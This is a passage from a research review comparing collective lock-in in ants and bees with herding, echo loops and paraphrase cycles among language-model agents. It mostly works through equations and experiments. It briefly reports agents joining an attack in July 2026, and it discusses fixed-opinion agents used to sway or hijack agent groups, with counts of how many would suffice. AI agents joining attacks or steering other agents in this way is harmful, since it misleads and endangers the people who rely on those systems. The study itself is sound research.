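The repeated runs are better evidence than the paper's separation score. That score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the average squared distance of one model's endpoints from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2.

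When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some of this convergence is expected because both agents respond to the same text. But models differed in how far they moved toward their partner's usual endpoint, with GPT-4.1 nano moving furthest and Claude Haiku least. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does when it debates a copy. A model's endpoint therefore depends on both the model and its partner.

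The debates did not generally make opinions more extreme. When copies of the same model had neutral roles, they settled at a level of support that depended on the model, without moving steadily toward either end of the scale. In debates between different models, some agents became more neutral, some changed sides and others kept their assigned position. So a conversation can settle into a recognisable style without an echo loop strengthening its opinions.

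### Paraphrase cycles

Clearer evidence of a cycle comes from a task with no conversation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked language models to paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording soon alternated between two similar sets of phrases. In one example, GPT-4o mini changed "safeguard" to "protection" and then back to "safeguard" in the next round.

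The researchers measured how much editing it takes to turn one text into another, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). With a prompt that demanded varied grammar, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. At a fixed point, successive texts would also be alike, so this pattern indicates an approximate two-step cycle.

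The instruction to rephrase pushes the model away from the current wording. If the model strongly prefers a few wordings, it is then likely to return to the previous text. When Wang and colleagues required each paraphrase to differ from the last two texts, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

The cycle also persisted despite small disturbances. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms in each round reduced the average similarity of texts two rounds apart only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words reduced it more, to 0.62. Alternating among four models did not end the cycle either, which suggests that the models tend toward similar wordings.

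The cycle was strong partly because the researchers normally kept the most probable of the ten candidate paraphrases produced in each round. It weakened when they chose one at random. Still, a single model rewriting its own text produced the cycle, so a recurring pattern in a conversation does not by itself show that the agents are influencing one another.

### Repeated steps in agent systems

Agents sometimes repeat actions as well as phrases. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, including step repetition, in which an agent repeats completed steps without making progress. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the first version of this work covered five software frameworks and 150 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the later dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks.

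*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy and lists step repetition as the most common failure, at 15.7%. The paper presents this figure as a result from its own runs, but it may be reprinted from Cemri and colleagues. It is probably a share of all recorded failures rather than of runs, because repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash.

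Repetition was therefore more common when that model succeeded. An agent may call the same tool several times because it is stuck, but it may also be checking whether a slow process has finished. Counting repeated steps cannot distinguish these cases or show a fixed point or cycle. To show a fixed point or cycle, an experimenter would need to make a small change and see whether the agent returned to the same steps. A single agent can also repeat its own steps without interacting with other agents.

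*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from runs that ended incorrectly. It can describe how errors spread in those runs, but without successful runs for comparison, it cannot show which patterns are just as common when agents get the right answer.

### Agents on public platforms

Researchers who observe deployed agents usually see events unfold only once. To tell whether agents influenced one another or acted alike because they shared a model, task or set of instructions, researchers need an independent baseline that shows what the agents would have done alone. They also need repeated runs to tell whether an option succeeded because agents preferred it or because it happened to come first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July 2026, but their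 joining is not enough to show that they imitated one another.

Several studies examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of posts soon became stable while individual posts remained varied. A steady mix of agents that ignored one another would also have a stable average, so this result does not show that interaction produced a fixed point.

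They tested for influence more directly by checking whether an agent's next ten posts were closer to its highly rated earlier posts than to its poorly rated ones. Shuffling the ratings gave about the same result. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another post, and found that its writing moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day. These comparisons are useful substitutes for an independent baseline, but averaging up to 20 posts could hide a brief influence or the spread of a single phrase.

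Echo loops are unlikely on most of Moltbook because agents seldom reply back and forth. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads and that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Agents also ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it was added to the checklist they executed. Shared instructions could therefore explain some behaviour that looks like a social norm.

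Other evidence suggests that agents do influence one another. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted their content toward patterns that received upvotes, which conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that attention was concentrated on a few posts, much as it is on human platforms, but differences in quality or timing could also cause this. Even clear imitation would be hard to attribute to the agents because, as *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out, any human with an API key (a code that lets a program use a service) could post on behalf of any registered agent.

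Agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki in June 2026 showed stronger signs of copying. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed edits under 1,201 usernames and reconstructed what each agent could have seen before it wrote. The chance that an agent used a particular form, such as "R4" or "#4" for round four, rose nearly in proportion to that form's share on the page. The slope, which would be 1 for exact proportionality, was 0.94 for names coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms.

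In 348 cases, most examples on the page used one form while most recent examples across the wiki used the other. Agents chose the page's majority form 72% of the time, which makes a wiki-wide trend a less likely explanation for the results. However, the researchers had no record of what the agents read, and agents with the same task may have shared a vocabulary.

The choice of page is even harder to interpret. Agents chose each page roughly in proportion to the page's share of the latest 100 edits, but this could happen without any copying. If a fifth of the active agents had the same task, a fifth of all edits might be on that task's page, and the next agent might have a one-in-five chance of needing it. An experimenter could test for copying by restoring several copies of the wiki, giving fresh agents the same tasks and changing only the list of recent edits.

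Even if the agents did copy, their response to wording would not produce bistability. De Marzo and colleagues model the chance of using form A as

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is form A's share of the examples on the page. The constants μ_A and μ_B are the chances of using form A or form B when the page shows only the other. The average share has one steady value, μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B), from any starting point. If μ_A is 0.03 and μ_B is 0.06, for example, form A eventually makes up a third of the uses.

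As with the song counts, though, early uses remain visible, so the group may approach that value very slowly. Doubling the number of uses closes only about 6% of the remaining gap for coined names, where μ_A + μ_B averages 0.09, and about 18% for typographic habits, where it averages 0.28. The first notes on a page can therefore influence its wording for as long as agents use the page.

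## Where the comparison between insects and language-model agents holds and fails

An ant at a fork compares two scent trails, while an agent in a majority-following experiment reads a list of opinions. The equations for the two choices look different but are the same near an even split.

### The algebra

The ant choice rule depends only on the ratio of k + c₁ to k + c₂, so it can take the form

p₁ = ½{1 + tanh[(n/2) ln((k + c₁)/(k + c₂))]}.

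This is exact. For the comparison with agents, let m be the difference in scent between the branches divided by their total. If the total is S, branch 1 holds S(1 + m)/2 and branch 2 holds S(1 − m)/2, which gives

p₁ = ½{1 + tanh[n artanh(am)]}, where a = S/(2k + S).

When m is small, artanh(am) is nearly equal to am. The rule then becomes ½{1 + tanh(βm)}, the agents' equation without a bias, with

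β = nS/(2k + S).

The ants' threshold for bistability, S > 2k/(n − 1), is equivalent to the agents' threshold, β > 1. For n = 2, k = 6 and S = 20, β is 40/32, or 1.25.

The groups also change over time in similar ways. The balance on a trail changes by (2p₁ − 1) − m per mean pheromone lifetime, and the balance in a group of unbiased agents changes by tanh(βm) − m per round. A round therefore corresponds to one mean pheromone lifetime, with new answers replacing old ones much as fresh scent replaces scent that has evaporated.

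Further from an even split, the two equations give different numbers. At β = 1.25, the ants settle with 90% on one branch and the agents with about 86% on one option. The ants' β also stays below n however busy the trail is, so it is less than 2 when n = 2. The 2024 work on coordination implies a β of about 3.5 for GPT-4 Turbo in groups of 1,000.

Quality also acts at different points in the two systems. Richer food affects only the ants that have visited it, which then lay more scent, whereas an agent's bias affects every answer it gives. At β = 1.25, a group of agents would leave the wrong majority if the bias h were above about 0.06, which is small enough that an agent in an evenly divided group would choose its favoured option only 54% of the time. Ants with the same β stay on the old branch until the new one is 25% better. These two figures are on different scales, but they show why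 the shared equation, which covers equal options, cannot be used to predict how much better an alternative must be for the group to switch.

### What a shared equation can explain

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar case in physics, the lattice gas automaton. In this model, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and change direction when they collide. Real fluids are not built this way, but the particles' averaged motion closely matches the flow of a fluid through a pipe. The automaton is a minimal model, a caricature that reproduces the large-scale behaviour of very different systems.

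In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that the explanation of fluid flow lies in demonstrating that the details in which fluids differ are irrelevant to the flow, not in the features such a model shares with real fluids. Physicists can demonstrate this by repeatedly averaging over small-scale detail and checking which systems end up with the same large-scale description. These systems form a universality class.

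Marc Lange objected that membership in such a class is itself a common feature. He also asked why shared membership would let the model explain the fluid but not let the fluid explain the model. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain why a pattern recurs across many systems, not why a particular fluid behaves as it does.

Povich (2018) argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that averaging shows that details are irrelevant but not why. He thinks a minimal model explains by representing what the outcome depends on, so we can use it to work out what would happen if things were different. For example, many liquid crystals have rod-shaped particles that give the material a preferred direction, so the ordinary fluid equations do not describe them, and we can establish this only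 by investigating the material.

In the ant and agent models, whether an even split is stable depends only on the slope of the response at that point, not on whether individuals detect the majority by scent or by reading. Just above the threshold, the size of the majority grows with the square root of β − 1 in both models. The 2025 preprint *Tuning regimes in ant foraging dynamics depend on the existence of bistability* finds the same transitions in ant models with different mechanisms.

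Kong and colleagues found lock-in in models of ant trails, moving animal groups and brain circuits, but in the circuit model it depended on how the neurons communicated. The same network had several stable states when the neurons sent all-or-nothing spikes, but not when they shared their exact voltages.

All these demonstrations are about models. Whether a real group meets their assumptions has to be tested, as it does with liquid crystals, and agents on a network can fail to meet them. Baumann and Starnini calculated how well one averaged response curve predicts the spread of a post. When every agent had seven contacts, the averaging caused no error. As they made the number of contacts more unequal while keeping the average at seven, the error grew to between 17% and 30% of the network, depending on the post. They found that no single number describing the response could correct this error.

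Povich's test separates the questions that can be answered with the shared equation from those that can't. If the slope β rises past 1, both kinds of group become bistable. Doubling the evaporation rate lowers the ants' β from 1.25 to 0.91, so they go back to using both branches. But it doesn't follow from the equation that faster forgetting would lower β in agents. A measured β above 1 is therefore a good reason to expect bistability among unbiased agents, but not to assume that whatever ends it in ants will also end it in agents.

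### The cases side by side

In the table, "measured" means an experimenter or field observer directly recorded or set the item. "Assumed" means the item comes from a model or an inference, and "absent" means the case lacks it.

| Case | State | Amplification | Negative feedback | Noise | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail lock-in | Most ants on one branch (measured) | Laying and following scent (measured) | Crowding at the food (measured) | Wrong turns that help a colony switch (assumed) | Food quality, through heavier marking (measured) |
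| Ant mill | Ants in a closed circle (measured) | Renewal of the scent they follow (assumed) | More errors on very strong trails (assumed) | Straying, thought to be rare (assumed) | Absent: the trail leads to neither nest nor prey |
| Swarm deadlock | Scouts divided between two sites (measured) | Dances for both sites (measured) | Stop signals against rival dancers (measured) | Chance in discovery and recruitment (assumed) | Scouts' visits to the sites (measured) |
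| Majority-following | Balance of opinion, m (measured) | Response to the list, β (measured) | Replacement of old answers (measured) | Variation between answers (measured) | Absent: the prompt gives no facts |
| Song cascade | Songs' shares of recommendations (measured) | Response to the counts (measured) | Absent: the counts never fall | Variation between independent choices (measured) | Titles and the lyrics of four songs (measured) |
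| Echo loop in conversation | Repeated themes or claims (measured) | Agents' own output returning as input (assumed) | Absent unless someone trims the transcript | Sampling of words (assumed) | Usually absent |

The entry for stop signals covers only that they exist and which bees they target. The idea that they rescue swarms from deadlock is still an inference from models. The noise column has the weakest evidence overall, because none of the experiments it relies on made a stuck group noisier to see whether it escaped.

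### Traces that do not fade

Pheromone evaporates, but recommendation counts and transcripts remain until someone removes them. The effect of this difference depends on whether individuals respond to each option's share of the total signal or to its absolute amount.

Suppose agents respond only to each option's share of the recommendations so far. After t recommendations, the next one changes the balance by about 1/t of the difference between the new choice and the old balance. The steady states are the same as with evaporation, but the group moves towards them more and more slowly as recommendations accumulate. The number of recommendations must grow 2.7-fold for the balance to move as far as a trail's would in one pheromone lifetime, and 22,000-fold to match ten lifetimes.

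Ants in the trail model respond to the amount of scent. Without evaporation, the scent would build up indefinitely and β would approach n, so any colony with n above 1 would eventually cross the threshold, even if its trail was faint at first. Agents may behave similarly if a count of 200 against 100 influences them more than 2 against 1. Permanent counts would then create stable states that fading counts would not, so persistence would change the predicted outcome as well as the speed of reaching it.

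A developer can choose how long information persists, by displaying only recent counts or deleting old messages, but this does not remove the problem. In the majority-following experiments, old answers disappeared as agents answered again, and some groups still stayed on the option their agents favoured less. Evaporation weakens an ant's preference because less scent remains, but if an agent responds only to proportions, forgetting old answers sooner leaves its preference unchanged.

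### Traffic and group size

More traffic makes an ant trail harder to leave. With n = 2 and k = 6, doubling S from 20 to 40 raises β from 1.25 to 1.54. There is no comparable rule for agents. The 2024 work found that majority-following usually weakened as groups grew, but De Marzo and colleagues later found that it stayed level or rose slightly. On networks, agents with more contacts shared a post after a smaller fraction of those contacts had shared it.

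The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because ants do not all follow one rule either. If k is zero, β equals n at any level of traffic, and in simulations with k = 0, adding foragers made ants use their food sources more evenly. Group size can therefore be treated as a variable that changes β by an amount researchers have to measure. If β falls below 1 as a group grows, the prediction is that adding agents removes the trap, which is the opposite of what happens on a busy ant trail.

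Wherever β stays above 1, larger groups of agents should, like larger groups of insects, take longer to shift past their tipping point by chance.

### Shared biases

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 agents each estimate something, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. Their average is then only as accurate as that of

50 / (1 + 49r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.1 this is about eight, and with r = 0.5 it is about two. Adding more agents cannot raise it above 1/r.

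Insects that follow the same rule can still make different errors, even though ants in a colony are usually close relatives and the trail model treats them as identical. Two honeybee scouts may respond to a good cavity in the same way but visit it separately, each making its own chance mistakes. Copies of a language model that read the same prompt may have no separate observations, so they may make the same errors.

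In the agents' equation, a shared bias changes only h and does not move the boundary of bistability. It does change the benefit of escaping, because a group freed from its majority returns to the bias its members share, which may be wrong. Mixing models may help a little. De Marzo and colleagues found that biases tended to be more alike within a family of models than between families, so mixing models from several developers should work better than mixing several sizes of one model.

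### Content and reasons

An ant learns little from scent beyond how strongly other ants have marked a path. An agent may also read why others chose an option, and it can respond to the subject itself. The comparison could still hold if content only sets the parameters of the feedback. This approach works well for a fixed post and prompt, where Baumann and Starnini accurately simulated how each post spread.

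However, a small change in the parameters can determine whether a group can get stuck on the option its agents favour less. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it can. If every agent then read an argument that raised h to 0.3, that stuck state would no longer exist, even though an agent's chance of choosing its favoured option in an evenly divided group would rise only from 69% to 77%.

The prediction changes more when agents share their reasons. An ant on a new branch leaves a faint trail beside a strong one, whereas an agent that finds an error in the majority's reasoning could send the others a correction that each can check. The time to escape would then depend on how soon some agent finds the error and whether the others read the correction, rather than on a chance shift in numbers. The majority-following experiments could not show this because their agents exchanged no reasons.

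Reasons may not always help. Hashemi and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced in the song experiment and found references to popularity in every log where counts were visible. Their agents could not talk to one another and had no incentive to conform, and they note that communication and such incentives could strengthen influence. Agents can also repeat an argument to one another until they count it several times.

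### Sampling temperature is not the ants' noise

De Marzo and colleagues note that β plays the role of an inverse temperature in the physics of magnets. Their measurements suggest that a language model's sampling temperature does not control the noise in a group, despite this analogy.

De Marzo and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B from 0.1 to 0.5, and β and h hardly changed. Sampling temperature divides a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. In the agents' equation, the log-odds of A against B are 2β(m + h). If sampling were the only source of randomness, β would be inversely proportional to temperature and would have fallen to a fifth of its value.

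The randomness probably came mostly from the prompts. Because the order and names in the list changed before every answer, a model could be almost certain of A with one version and of B with another. Sampling temperature would have little effect on such answers.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not weaken herding in the song experiment either. This does not count against the idea that noise can release a group, because a lower temperature should mean less noise. Testing that idea would require raising the temperature.

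In the equation, randomness weakens a majority whatever its source, which supports the analogy. If a fraction q of answers are coin flips, the slope of the response falls to (1 − q)β, and unbiased agents have only one stable state once q exceeds 1 − 1/β. That is 20% of answers at β = 1.25 and 50% at β = 2. But a lost ant can also find better food and mark the way to it, while a coin flip gives the group no information. An agent that ignores the counts and reads songs chosen at random is a closer counterpart to the ant, because it could move the group towards better songs as well as break up the majority.

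### Selection and training

Natural selection would have worked against ant colonies whose ants responded badly to scent. This gives some reason to expect the strength of an ant's response to suit the conditions its colony usually meets. Language-model agents have no such history. According to De Marzo and colleagues, safety work concentrates almost entirely on the behaviour of individual models. Training may never have penalised a model for a β that leads a group into a trap.

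Two groups with the same response curve will still have the same stable states, whether natural selection or training produced the curve. Developers could also select among prompts by running groups of agents under many of them and keeping those that let the groups recover from a bad start.

The difference in origin does affect how far a measurement generalizes. Biologists use one estimate of n for a species, with some caution about test conditions. For agents, changing only the introduction to a list of opinions moved some pairs of options across the boundary of bistability, so a β measured under one prompt is a poor guide to β under another.

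### Which remedies carry over

None of these experiments set out to test an insect remedy on language-model agents, but two of them come close.

Scouts that inspect sites for themselves can draw a swarm away from an early favourite. In the song experiment, letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence from independent judgment. Cascades still occurred, however, and the agents could see the counts while choosing what to read. Hiding the counts from some agents would match independent scouting more closely.

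The other remedy relies on a few well-informed individuals, such as the Argentine ants that turn round on the trail and mark it heavily after finding better food. Their counterparts are the agents with fixed opinions that De Marzo and colleagues added to their groups. They studied these agents mainly as a means of attack, but their equation can also be used to calculate how many would free a stuck group. If β = 2, h = 0.2 and the group is stuck on the option its agents favour less, fixed agents equal to about 4% of the ordinary ones, or two or three in a group of 50, would free it. Pushing the same group off its favoured option would take about 40%, or 20 agents.

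A rescue therefore needs few fixed agents only if the other agents' own preference is right. If copies of a model share a mistaken bias, a rescue needs the higher number. Fixed agents need not be numerous if they are prominent, since each agent responds to the opinions it sees. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a minority could make itself look larger by posting more. A few ants can likewise build a strong trail by depositing more pheromone.

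Crowding is the best-supported remedy in ants, but it has no tested counterpart in language-model agents. A developer could imitate it by closing an option to new agents once it has a certain number of supporters. The excluded agents might also have to examine other options, because crowding worked in the ant simulation largely by sending unfed ants to search elsewhere.

Stop signals are also untested in language-model agents. An agent could send objections to supporters of a rival option, which might help a group divided between two good plans. But if a large majority already favored one plan, most objections would come from that majority, so the rule would make a mistaken choice harder to reverse.

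Kong and colleagues suggest another possibility, based on equations rather than language models. When the environment changed in their simulations, the agents with the fewest neighbours usually detected the change first. With binary messages and a social weight of 1, an agent whose neighbours all hold the old view needs an observation above 3 to switch if it has three neighbours, and above 8 if it has eight.

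A developer might therefore give some agents few contacts so that they can act as scouts. This could have the opposite effect with language-model agents, because a single contact can be very persuasive. In the post-sharing experiment, one sharer among three contacts was usually enough to make an agent share the post about gun ownership. The scouts would need their own observations, and the developer would have to check that the scouts rely on those observations.
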